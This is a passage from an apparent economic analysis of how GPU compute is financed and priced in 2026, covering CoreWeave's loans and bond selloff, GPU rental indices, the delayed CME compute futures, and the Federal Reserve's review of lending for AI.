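Separate subsidiaries protect the lenders better than they protect CoreWeave. Lenders on the $8.5 billion loan have almost no claim on the parent, but the parent guarantees the other six loans, one of them only in part. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, by the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), calculates that creditors can pursue the company itself for $41.6 billion of its $46.9 billion of debt. A customer that stops paying could therefore hurt the whole company.

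The table combines interest rates from CoreWeave's first-quarter filing with balances that Cape Fear Advisors took from later filings. CoreWeave numbers the loans in order and calls them DDTLs, for "delayed draw term loans".

| Loan | Effective interest rate, March 2026 | Owed, end of June 2026 | Owed, end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | 15% | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| DDTL 2.0 | 11% | $3.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
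| DDTL 2.1 | 9% | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| DDTL 3.0 | 9% | $2.2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| DDTL 4.0 (the $8.5 billion loan) | 7% | $2.8 billion | $4.6 billion |
| DDTL 5.0 | not yet signed | $1.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| DDTL 5.5 | not yet signed | none | $1.6 billion |

The rate fell by more than half between the first loan and the fifth, and the range of lenders widened. The law firm Kirkland (2026), which advised on DDTL 5.0, describes it as the first such loan that banks sold to the public market, where investors can trade it. So up to the summer of 2026, lenders made it steadily easier for a neocloud with a signed contract to order chips.

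### What the chips are worth as security

A lender that seizes chips can recover only what they sell for, and people disagree about how fast chips lose value. Cloud firms spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts, but Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that some investors publicly dispute that schedule.

Rents suggest a faster decline, at least for a time. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the short-term rent of Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or roughly 34% a year. The next table compares the chip's resale value, falling at this rate or at a slower 20% a year, with the balance on a loan repaid in equal instalments over five years. It assumes that resale values follow rents, and every figure is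 a percentage of the original cost.

| Years after purchase | Chip value, falling 20% a year | Chip value, falling 34% a year | Loan balance, 70% advance rate | Loan balance, 90% advance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 1 | 80 | 66 | 56 | 72 |
| 2 | 64 | 44 | 42 | 54 |
| 3 | 51 | 29 | 28 | 36 |
| 4 | 41 | 19 | 14 | 18 |

If the chips lose value quickly, they still cover a loan made at a 70% advance rate, but by a small margin. At a 90% rate, they would be worth less than the outstanding balance for most of the loan's life.

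The decline has not been steady. CoreWeave's managers said its older chips, including the H100's generation, rented for 30 to 50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. A lender who assumed a constant decline of 34% a year would have been too pessimistic about 2026. But a loan signed now runs into the 2030s, and the lender cannot count on a shortage lasting that long.

Resale might also bring in less than a rental index suggests. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, discusses a $5 billion debt deal under which lenders could take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and rent it to others. About 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, and a large cluster needs engineers who know its faults. If those engineers leave when the borrower defaults, the lender receives a cluster that may not run properly.

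The terms of CoreWeave's loans suggest that lenders care more about the rental contract than the chips. Under the DDTL 2.0 agreement, loans classed as investment grade cover 90% of the equipment's cost. Loans below investment grade cover only 60% and carry interest 13 percentage points above the benchmark rate for dollar loans. A seized chip is worth the same whoever rented it, so a lender relying mainly on resale would have little reason to treat the two kinds of loan so differently.

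### The fall in October 2026

On 13 October the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on some CoreWeave bonds had briefly passed 15%. The company's shares fell more than 15% the next day. Deutscher reports that Oracle lost 8.8% and the server maker Dell 11.3%, while several smaller cloud firms lost more than 10%.

Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported that the bonds CoreWeave issued in April, due in 2031, yielded more than 16% on 15 October. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because a buyer pays less for the same interest and repayment. For example, a bond that pays 10% a year and has four and a half years left yields 16% at a price of about 81 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave's payments on its existing bonds did not change, but investors would probably demand a similar yield on new ones.

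The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached about 1,000 basis points, or $1 million a year for every $10 million insured. Reuters put it at about 1,200 in a report the next day, which Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes. Reuters also calculated that a price of 1,000 implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. The usual approximation is

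chance of default = 1 − e^(−5s/(1 − R))

where s is the yearly price of insurance as a share of the debt and R is the share that creditors recover after a default. With s = 0.10, a recovery of 50% gives 63%, and the 40% that traders often assume gives about 57%. Both probably exceed the true risk, since sellers of insurance charge more than the loss they expect.

Reuters reported that CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt, somewhat more than the company's accounts show. CoreWeave owed $21.6 billion in principal at the end of 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that its debt rose by $25.9 billion over the next nine months, which brings the total to $47.5 billion. The September balance sheet shows a lower figure, $46.9 billion, because accountants deduct discounts and issue costs. Rounding and new loans in October could explain the remaining difference between the $47.5 billion and Reuters's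 figure.

CoreWeave also planned to spend far more than its expected revenue. In August it had raised its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 by $4 billion, to between $35 billion and $39 billion, while analysts expected revenue of about $13 billion.

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told employees that the market was acting irrationally and that the company's backlog of signed contracts more than supported its debts. The backlog was $104 billion in June and $132.5 billion in September, well above the debt. But it measures future revenue before costs, and CoreWeave can collect most of it only after building the data centres. Much of it also depends on three customers, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

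A better reason for bondholders to worry is that they lent to the parent company, which receives a deal's income only after that deal's own lenders have been paid. At the end of September, the seven loans in the table totalled $17.6 billion, less than 40% of CoreWeave's debt. Much of the rest depended on the income left after payments on such loans.

Some of the pressure came from outside the company. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* notes that the Federal Reserve had recently raised interest rates and that investors expected another rise soon, just as they were becoming more sceptical about AI lending.

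### CoreWeave's plan in November

CoreWeave presented a new financing plan with its third-quarter results on 10 November. Its managers said that loans to subsidiaries could cover 70 to 100% of a deal's equipment and building costs. Customers would pay more in advance, including about $9 billion over the next three months. At current yields, the parent would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027. Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that Intrator expects customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia to provide most of the capital for 2027.

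The company's loan agreements support only part of the claim of 70% to 100%. Cape Fear Advisors found advance rates between 60% and 90%, and the newest loan covers at most 70% of the spending on any date. If that limit applied to all of the $37 billion to $39 billion CoreWeave now plans to spend in 2026, the parent company would need more than $11 billion from other sources. Future loans could cover a larger share, especially when a large customer backs them.

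CoreWeave's managers were already negotiating another loan against customer contracts. According to Dina, they expected it to be rated investment grade and to yield 7 to 7.5%, about half the yield on the company's bonds. Lenders were thus willing to finance a particular contract cheaply, but demanded a very high yield on bonds that gave them a general claim on the company.

The promise about unsecured debt is a large change. CoreWeave's borrowing grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $14.5 billion of that was unsecured. The unsecured debt includes convertible notes, which pay little interest because holders can exchange them for shares. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, now expects the parent company to take on less than $5 billion of new debt through 2027. The promise applies only "at current yields," so the company could return to the bond market if yields fall.

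Old debts will make the plan harder to keep. CoreWeave must repay almost $11 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion it expected in June. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that between 43% and 62% of this is not part of the loans to subsidiaries. The company also forecast more than $1 billion of interest for the fourth quarter of 2026, which again exceeds its expected operating income.

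Operating income understates the cash CoreWeave generates because it subtracts depreciation, which takes no cash out of the business. CoreWeave's operations brought in almost $2 billion of cash in the third quarter. However, customers' advance payments were slightly larger than that sum, so the company already depended on them before it announced the plan.

### What a higher cost of capital does to a GPU-hour

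Suppose each installed chip costs $50,000, loses 20% of its value in a year and is busy 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. At an 8% cost of capital, the owner must earn $14,000 (28% of the price) in the first year to cover depreciation and capital, or about $2.28 per busy hour, before electricity and other running costs. At 16%, the owner must earn $18,000, or about $2.94 per busy hour.

| Yearly cost of capital | Capital cost per GPU-hour, 20% depreciation | Capital cost per GPU-hour, 34% depreciation |
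|---|---|---|
| 8% | $2.28 | $3.42 |
| 12% | $2.61 | $3.75 |
| 16% | $2.94 | $4.08 |

Depreciation again has the larger effect. Raising it from 20% to 34% adds $1.14, while raising the cost of capital from 8% to 16% adds about 65 cents.

The jump from 8% to 16% also overstates the effect of October's bond fall on a typical CoreWeave deal, because the parent's bonds pay for only part of it. Suppose a loan at 7.5% covers 70% of a deal's cost and parent bonds cover the other 30%. If the bonds cost 10%, roughly what CoreWeave's older ones did, the average cost of capital is 8.25% and the chip's capital cost is $2.30 an hour. If they cost 16%, the average is about 10% and the chip's capital cost is $2.45 an hour. The higher bond yield would therefore add about 15 cents an hour, or 6%. That is enough to make a deal with a thin margin unprofitable, but few customers who badly need chips would turn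 them down because of it.

The example assumes that the parent can borrow. If investors refuse to buy its bonds and nobody else supplies the 30%, the deal fails even if the rent would easily cover $2.45. So a neocloud's supply can fall much further than you would expect from its average cost of capital.

### Did expensive credit raise rents that autumn?

Rents and borrowing costs both rose in 2026, but higher borrowing costs do not explain CoreWeave's price increases well. Its managers said that prices rose about 25% across its products in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Most of the increase therefore came months before its bonds collapsed, when the company could still raise money with little trouble.

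CoreWeave did not reduce its building after the collapse either. In November it raised the lower end of its capital expenditure forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion. It had spent $14.5 billion in the third quarter, above the planned $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion, because it brought deliveries forward.

Electricity was a more immediate limit. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave signed contracts for more than 900 megawatts of additional power in the third quarter but started using only about 200. At the end of September, about 2.9 gigawatts of its contracted power was not yet in use. In November the company raised its revenue and profit forecasts but kept its year-end target for power in use just above 1.85 gigawatts. More money probably would not have put many more of its chips into service that autumn.

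Smaller neoclouds had fewer ways to raise money. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the high-yield bond market waited for the US midterm elections to pass. Feeley quotes Musk's claim that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk has an interest in making this claim, since his company SpaceX has such revenue and competes for the same chips. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, gave Reuters a milder account, saying investors were still comfortable financing projects but wanted more compensation for those further from completion.

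Even if lenders turned away some neoclouds, the total supply of chips in use may have fallen by less than those companies would have bought, because another buyer can take a cancelled order while Nvidia's chips are scarce. Musk wrote that SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion for GPUs, and the hyperscalers were still buying. Tight credit would then affect who owns the chips more than how many are in use. It would reduce total supply only if the financially stronger buyers lacked the electricity or sites to run them.

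Tighter credit therefore probably added little to rents in autumn 2026, and strong demand and slow power connections explain much more. It could still affect rents later, because a neocloud that could not borrow in October may have no chips to install in 2027. A count of cancelled orders would help settle the question, but private lenders rarely publish the loans they refuse.

### When customers pay in advance

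About 70% of CoreWeave's deals in 2026 included a prepayment, according to its managers, and some customers paid the full value of the contract up front. The $9 billion that the company expects to receive over three months is far more than the $3.5 billion that prepayments added to its cash in the first nine months of the year, but the $9 billion includes deposits, so the figures are not fully comparable. More than $3 billion of it relates to equipment already running, so that part will relieve CoreWeave's finances without directly paying for new chips.

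Prepayment works because CoreWeave's largest customers can borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave can. A customer that borrows $1 billion to pay a year early spends about $74 million on interest at 7.35%, the rate Meta pays on its 2046 bonds. CoreWeave would pay $160 million to borrow the same sum at 16%. A $100 million rent discount leaves both better off, provided that CoreWeave delivers. If CoreWeave goes bankrupt first, the customer may recover only part of its money, so a careful customer will want a larger discount or some security.

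Customer prepayment changes who chooses what gets built. A lender prefers a long contract with a creditworthy customer and cares little about what the chips will do. A customer that prepays chooses which chips it wants, and when, according to its own plans for training and running models. By paying the parent's 30% share, it can rescue a deal that the bond market would have stopped. Lenders must still approve the other 70% unless the customer pays for everything.

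Smaller AI developers are likely to lose out. A start-up might offer 10% more per GPU-hour than Meta and still not get the chips, because it cannot pay a year ahead. Only customers with enough cash or credit can then compete on price for the last chips. CoreWeave still has some reason to keep serving the others. Its managers said short-term contracts had improved its margins, and in the third quarter it closed a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter contracts.

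A tax on chips could strengthen the large customers further. A tax that added 10% to the $50,000 cost of an installed chip would raise the hourly capital cost by about 23 cents at 8%. The effect on financing could be greater, because if lenders still advanced only 70% of the pre-tax price, the parent's share would rise by a third, from $15,000 to $20,000 per chip. A customer able to prepay could cover the extra $5,000, but a neocloud serving smaller customers might have to cancel the order.

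Licensing rules would affect these loans even if officials approved nearly every application. A lender that seizes a cluster needs to rent or sell it quickly, before the chips lose more value. If each new operator or tenant first needed a licence, the lender would have fewer possible buyers or tenants and would wait longer to find one, so it would probably offer a lower advance rate from the start.

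## Renting and hedging GPUs: rental prices and the first compute futures

A lender that seizes a cluster and a start-up that cannot pay a year ahead both depend on the open rental market, where customers rent GPUs for a few hours or weeks at the going rate. Price mostly decides who gets a GPU there, since a customer who offers 10% more should usually get it. But the market is small compared with the stock of chips. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), cites an estimate by the financial economist Federico Bandi. Bandi values the services of all the AI compute in place at the end of 2025 at between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. Owners use most of this compute themselves or commit it to long contracts, so little of it ever gets a public price.

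### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

In 2023, AI developers wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could deliver, and rental prices were high. Prices then fell for about two years as deliveries caught up and newer chips offered more computing for the money. The SemiAnalysis index that Feeley cites was down about 57% by October 2025.

The price of AI output fell much further. According to *AI Token Futures Market*, a million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) from a model of GPT-4's ability cost about $60 in early 2023 and under $1.50 in early 2025. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of that fall, and more efficient models, software and hardware explain most of the rest. A falling price for AI services is therefore a poor guide to chip rental prices.

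Rents rose in 2026. As the last section reported, CoreWeave rented out its older chips for 30 to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier, though it had fallen 1.8% in the latest week. These increases may not have returned the H100 to its 2023 rent. The rent had fallen 57% by October 2025 and would have to rise 133% from there to recover, so a 50% increase would still leave it about a third below the 2023 level.

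Prices on long contracts may have risen more. DoNews' *Nvidia GPU Rents Rise Across the Board* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that customers are renewing multi-year contracts for H100-generation GPUs at twice the original price. If those customers first signed during the 2023 shortage, they would now be paying far more than at the earlier peak, which is hard to reconcile with the October index. A doubling from the low rents of 2025 is more plausible. Nvidia also benefits when buyers believe that old chips hold their value, because that belief helps them justify buying new ones.

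Nvidia's newer B200 chip reached data centres in large numbers only in 2025, so it has no rental price record from the first shortage. Rents for its generation, Blackwell, also rose in 2026, and DoNews reports that the later B300's rent has risen more than 60% since its launch. On 28 November 2026 the implied rent, an estimate rather than a record of completed rentals, was $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

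### Why the measures disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of H100 rents from the same week in October. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% more.

The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a tiny provider counted about as much as a large one. It may also have included rates that no customer had accepted. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, which often come with a discount, and adjusts outlying prices. A lender who used the advertised median to forecast a neocloud's income could easily overestimate it.

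Measured changes in rent also depend on the length of the rental. Suppose a cloud firm rents out 80% of its chips on three-year contracts at $2 an hour and the rest on demand. If the on-demand rent rises from $2 to $3, the firm's average rent rises only to $2.20. An index of on-demand rents would accurately show a 50% increase, and the firm's accounts would accurately show a 10% increase.

Prices also differ by region, level of service and the network connecting the chips. In CME Group's announcement of the futures (2026), Carmen Li, who runs the price-data firm Silicon Data, said that two buyers of identical capacity could pay "wildly different prices". Li was promoting Silicon Data's index, but the October gap supports her claim.

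Some of the movement may be noise. In the week to 28 November, the implied B200 rent rose 4.7% while the implied B300 rent fell 5.7%, which cut the B300's premium over the B200 from about 27% to 14%. The two chips do similar work, so a swing of that size suggests thin data at least as much as a change in demand.

### Fixed discounts for AI services

Prices respond even less where AI firms sell the output of their chips. These firms need enough chips for the busiest hour of the day. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* takes a daily usage pattern from one public marketplace, and with that pattern, a fleet that just covers the peak is 69% busy on average. Providers sell the spare capacity at a discount to customers who can wait.

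Providers hardly ever change the discount for slower service. Across the services listed on one large marketplace on 31 October 2026, the median price was half the standard price for both slower "flex" service and work that could wait up to a day, and double for priority service. These ratios stay the same whether the chips are idle or fully used. When too many customers want the cheaper service, providers limit how much each may use or make them wait, so customers can be delayed without a price increase or a refusal by a regulator.

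*Spot Markets for AI Inference* calculates what a provider with some market power should charge for work that can wait, rather than a fixed discount. The best price is halfway between the standard price and the provider's cost of supplying the capacity, including the value of any other work displaced. If the standard price is $10 and idle chips cost almost nothing to use, the best price is about $5, which matches the usual 50% discount. If the chips are nearly full and the displaced work is worth $6, the best price is $8. In a simulated week, adjusting prices this way raised profit by 7.4% over the fixed discount and left customers whose work could wait better off.

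Cloud firms began selling idle computers at variable "spot" prices in 2009, but Amazon later replaced customers' bids with smoother prices that it set itself. Customers seem to value a predictable bill. Fixed prices give them one, but also hide how scarce the chips are.

### The CME contracts and their delay

Futures offer another way to make costs predictable. CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, planned to list separate contracts on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026. On 21 September the CFTC delayed the launch by extending its review to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, as the Chinese financial site JRJ reported in *AI Compute Futures' October Listing Plan Changes* (2026). On 4 November CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, according to JRJ's *Wall Street's AI Compute Futures Dream Suffers Another Setback* (2026). Trading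 can start in early 2027 at the earliest.

CME Group has already published the terms in *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month. A buyer and a seller agree on a price per GPU-hour for one of the next 36 months, and the exchange transfers gains and losses between them as the market price moves. Trading ends on the last business day of the contract month, and the contract settles in cash against Silicon Data's rental index. If the index is above the agreed price, the seller pays the buyer the difference on all 730 hours, and if it is below, the buyer pays the seller. Each cent of difference is worth $7.30 per contract.

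Silicon Data gathers prices from many kinds of supplier, including hyperscalers, but CME Group's *Compute Futures* specifies that the two indices behind the futures track only on-demand rents at neoclouds. A company that rents from Amazon on a two-year contract would therefore be hedging with prices from a different kind of supplier and a different kind of contract.

### A hedge for 100 chips

Suppose an AI developer will need 100 H100s for one month next spring, or 73,000 GPU-hours, and will rent them at the market rate at that time. It buys 100 futures contracts at a hypothetical price of $2.80 per GPU-hour. If the index settles at $3.30, the futures pay it 50 cents an hour, or $36,500 in total, which offsets the higher rent. If the index settles at $2.40, the developer loses $29,200 on the futures but saves the same amount on rent.

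This hedge works perfectly only if the developer's rent equals the index. Otherwise, its cost per hour is the futures price plus the gap between its rent and the index, which traders call the basis.

| Index at settlement | Developer's own rent | Rent for the month | Gain or loss on futures | Net cost | Net cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.30 | $3.30 | $240,900 | +$36,500 | $204,400 | $2.80 |
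| $2.40 | $2.40 | $175,200 | −$29,200 | $204,400 | $2.80 |
| $3.30 | $3.60 | $262,800 | +$36,500 | $226,300 | $3.10 |
| $2.40 | $3.00 | $219,000 | −$29,200 | $248,200 | $3.40 |

In the last row, the hedge increases the developer's cost. The developer's own supplier raised its rent to $3.00 even though the index fell, and the loss on the futures added another 40 cents an hour. This could happen to a developer whose software or data ties it to one cloud firm.

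A non-member of the exchange would pay $5.50 to trade each contract electronically and $1.35 to settle it, less than one cent per GPU-hour in total. The daily payments could be more of a nuisance. If the futures price dropped by 50 cents soon after the purchase, the developer would have to pay $36,500 months before it saved anything on rent. The hedge also works better if the final settlement averages the index over the month. If it used only the last day's index, a developer paying rent every day might not be compensated for an increase that reversed before then.

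*AI Token Futures Market* estimates how much a hedge could help. It simulates a company that buys tokens during a boom in demand, and finds that token futures would reduce the volatility of its costs by 62 to 78%. That result depends on how closely the contract tracks what the company pays. With the best-sized hedge,

remaining volatility = original volatility × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between changes in the company's own cost and changes in the futures price. A reduction of 62 to 78% needs a correlation of about 0.92 to 0.98. At 0.8 the reduction is 40%, and at 0.5 it is only 13%. Since measures of the rent of a single chip can differ by 29%, many GPU customers would probably do worse than in the simulation.

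### What a forward price would do for lenders

A cloud firm would take the other side of the trade, selling futures to fix the rent it will receive, which could help it borrow. An H100 that is busy 70% of the time earns about $16,800 a year at $2.74 an hour. A cautious lender who expects rents to fall 34% a year would count on about $35,200 over three years. If the lender requires income of 1.4 times the loan payments, as in two of CoreWeave's older loans, that income supports total payments of about $25,100, ignoring running costs.

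Suppose the firm can sell futures at prices that fall only 20% a year. It can fix about $41,000 of income over the three years, which supports payments of about $29,300, or 16% more. The gain comes from replacing the lender's guess with a price at which someone else has agreed to take the risk. If traders expected rental prices to fall faster than the lender did, hedging would shrink the loan.

Such a market could make supply more responsive to price. At present, a neocloud usually needs a long contract with a creditworthy customer before it can borrow. With futures, a rise in the price for 2028 could help it finance an order for chips before any large customer had signed, and it could then rent those chips to start-ups. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the CFTC cites, recommended improving the financial market for compute to give start-ups and academics more access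 to computing capacity.

Futures lock in the price of a GPU-hour but don't guarantee that anyone will rent it. A firm that expects its chips to be busy 70% of the time should sell seven contracts for every ten chips. If half its customers then leave while the market rent rises, it loses money on the futures and has too little rental income to cover the loss. Li concedes that futures cannot solve weak demand or poor investment decisions.

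The contracts also extend only 36 months, while CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 runs for six years. Trading is usually light in the most distant months of a new future, so lenders might get a reliable price for only the first year or two. Hedging that period would still give them some protection, especially because a chip earns most of its rent early.

### Thin trading and the regulator's doubts

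An exchange may list a future only if traders cannot easily manipulate it. The CFTC doubts that compute meets this standard yet, because buyers and sellers agree on most prices in private and a few large firms may have the power to influence them. The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). In one, Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned that there are so few on-demand rentals that traders could move their price cheaply.

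An invented example shows why he may be right. A trader holds 10,000 contracts, so each 10-cent rise in the index at settlement is worth $730,000. The index averages 100,000 GPU-hours of rentals a day over a 30-day month. The trader rents a fifth of those hours at 50 cents above the market price, which raises the average by 10 cents and costs an extra $300,000. This leaves the trader $430,000 ahead, with the GPU-hours to use or sublet. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, adds that related companies could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand. The overpayment would then stay within the group, so the manipulation would cost almost nothing.

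Limits on position size and a wider sample of rentals would make this harder. But if the wider sample mixed on-demand rents with long contracts, the index might be less useful to hedgers. Ownership is another concern, because the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and has assigned three teams to trade contracts based on Silicon Data's prices.

Power futures are the best argument that the problems can be solved. Nobody can store much electricity cheaply, and its price varies by place and hour, yet *AI Token Futures Market* points out that power futures have worked since the 1990s. But megawatt-hours are interchangeable, whereas Nvidia replaces its chips every year or two. By the time an H100 contract for late 2029 settled, the chip would be seven years old. Firms that moved to newer chips would have to hedge with a contract for an older one. In the last week of November, for example, a cloud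 firm that owned B300s and had hedged at B200 prices would have lost on both the hedge and its chips' rent: the B200 rent rose about 43 cents and the B300 rent fell about 66 cents.

Nvidia's dominance creates a risk that power markets mostly lack. The company knows the release date and price of its next chip before anyone else, and either can change the value of every existing chip. The CFTC also expects most early compute futures to settle in cash because delivering compute would be difficult, and cash is of limited use to a customer who cannot find a chip at all.

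While the review lasts, the market in compute prices itself needs regulatory permission. CME agreed to the second delay on condition that other regulated exchanges do not list similar contracts in the meantime. Intercontinental Exchange, working with the data firm Ornn, and Architect Financial Technologies had both announced rival products in May (Willkie, 2026). Each uses a different price benchmark, according to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained that the prediction market Kalshi offered something similar without such a long review, according to *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that without a US market, trading could move offshore.

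### What the rise in rents says about supply

GPU rents were higher in 2026, and B200 rents are some evidence, though not proof, that supply barely responds to price. The $50,000 chip in the CoreWeave example needed to earn at most $4.08 an hour to cover depreciation and a 16% cost of capital. A chip at twice that price would need at most $8.16, plus running costs, while the implied B200 rent was $9.52. Owners who could add B200s at normal cost would have a strong reason to do so, so a gap of this size suggests that something other than cost is stopping them.

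The comparison somewhat overstates owners' profits. On-demand rents include a premium for the risk that a chip sits idle between customers, and an owner has to earn more in the first year if rents will fall later. B200 rents still suggest that supply responds little to price over a few months, but they are weak evidence of how it responds over several years.

We cannot infer the elasticity from price alone, because price depends on both demand and supply. Bandi notes that the price of compute reflects both the cost of running data centres and the value of the work customers do with them. In the first example of the background section, with a supply elasticity of 0.2, a jump in demand raised the price about 40% and the quantity about 7%. If demand stays the same but a shortage or a rule cuts the amount suppliers offer at each price by a third, an index of rents would show the same 40% rise,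 but the quantity would fall about 29%.

The second case cannot be the main explanation for rising rents in 2026, because capacity was growing too. Amazon was installing a chip about every 14 seconds and CoreWeave was adding power, so demand must have grown faster than capacity.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the cost of producing tokens had fallen almost 60% since May and that this had increased the use of compute, according to DoNews. But if the whole saving came from chips producing more tokens, each GPU-hour now yields about 2.5 times as many, and the need for GPU-hours grows only if customers use more than 2.5 times as many tokens. With a demand elasticity of 0.7, the top of the range that *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* assumes, they would use 1.9 times as many, and the need for GPU-hours would fall by 24%. Either customers respond to price much more strongly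 than that, or they wanted more AI for other reasons, such as better agents.

Estimating the elasticity of supply requires an estimate of how capacity would have changed if rents had stayed the same. If rents rise 40% in a year and capacity rises 50%, those two figures alone are not enough to calculate the elasticity.

| What supply would have done at unchanged rents | Implied supply elasticity |
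|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 1.2 |
| Grown 40%, from orders placed earlier | 0.2 |
| Fallen 10%, because of a new restriction | 1.5 |

The second row is probably closest to 2026, since cloud firms had ordered many of that year's chips and buildings before rents began to rise. This again suggests that supply responded weakly within the year. But restrictions, physical shortages and, to a smaller extent, tight credit may also have held supply back, and no rental index can separate their effects.

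Researchers could learn more by studying events that shift only supply or only demand. The release of a popular AI model can raise demand within hours, long before anyone can install more chips. Researchers could then estimate the very short-run elasticity of supply by comparing the rise in rents over the next few days with the number of chips that owners move from internal work to the rental market. Futures prices would help with the longer run. If the price for next month jumped while the price for two years ahead barely moved, traders would be expecting the shortage to end, through either new supply or weaker demand.

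A government that capped compute and then watched rents to see whether the cap was working would face the same difficulty. Rents would rise if the cap was holding back supply, but they would also rise in a boom that never reached the cap. The price of a tradable permit would be more informative, because a permit is worth almost nothing until the cap limits someone. With a tax on GPU-hours, officials watching rents could make the opposite mistake and overlook a real effect. While the number of chips is nearly fixed, owners cannot pass much of the tax on to renters, so rents would hardly change at first even if the tax were already discouraging new orders.

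## The Federal Reserve's review of lending for AI

A government can influence the supply of compute without writing rules about AI, because it already supervises many of the lenders. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, oversees the country's largest banks and reports twice a year on weaknesses that could spread through the financial system. In February 2026 its staff economists were not yet much concerned about technology companies' debts, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). The Financial Stability Report of 13 November was the first to include a separate section on borrowing for data centres.

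Investors had also become more worried about AI. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in September and October, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

### What the Fed counted

The amounts below come from Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

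| What the Fed measured | Amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | more than $680 billion | Some private placements |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | more than $1.1 trillion | Private credit |
| Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven technology firms | more than $3 trillion | Commitments of AI developers, neoclouds and property developers |
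| Exposure of the largest US bank holding companies | close to $1 trillion | Debt that funds and insurers hold |

The $680 billion is about five times what borrowers raised in all of 2023. Advanced computing's share of investment-grade debt from companies outside finance rose from less than 6% to about 31% over the same period.

The Fed included public bond sales and securities that companies sell to large institutions under a US exemption called Rule 144A. It excluded private placements under Section 4(a)(2), another exemption, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements notes that the special-purpose vehicles behind data centres commonly raise debt through private placements, so the Fed may have missed part of the borrowing that hyperscalers keep off their own accounts.

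The banks' $1 trillion covers lending to large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. A loan to Microsoft counts the same as one to a heavily indebted developer, so the total gives little idea of how much the banks might lose.

### What is in the $3 trillion

The $3 trillion is mostly future lease and purchase commitments rather than hidden debt. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recalculates the figure from the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and gets $3.18 trillion. Leases that have yet to start account for $1.14 trillion, and purchase and supply contracts for $1.93 trillion. Guarantees for other companies add at most $115 billion, about 4% of the total. Some of the purchases have little to do with chips, since Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts includes content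 as well as supplies and energy.

The Fed also added up payments due over many years without discounting them. Twenty yearly rent payments of $1 billion each count as $20 billion, although at an interest rate of 6.5% they are worth about $11 billion today. The Fed therefore cautioned that the total is "not directly comparable" with debt.

The leases are better evidence of how far financing is ahead of capacity. Microsoft alone has signed $329 billion of leases that have not started. A data-centre lease normally starts when the building is ready, so developers can borrow against a signed lease well before the campus supplies any compute.

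### Why the Bank of England's figure is higher

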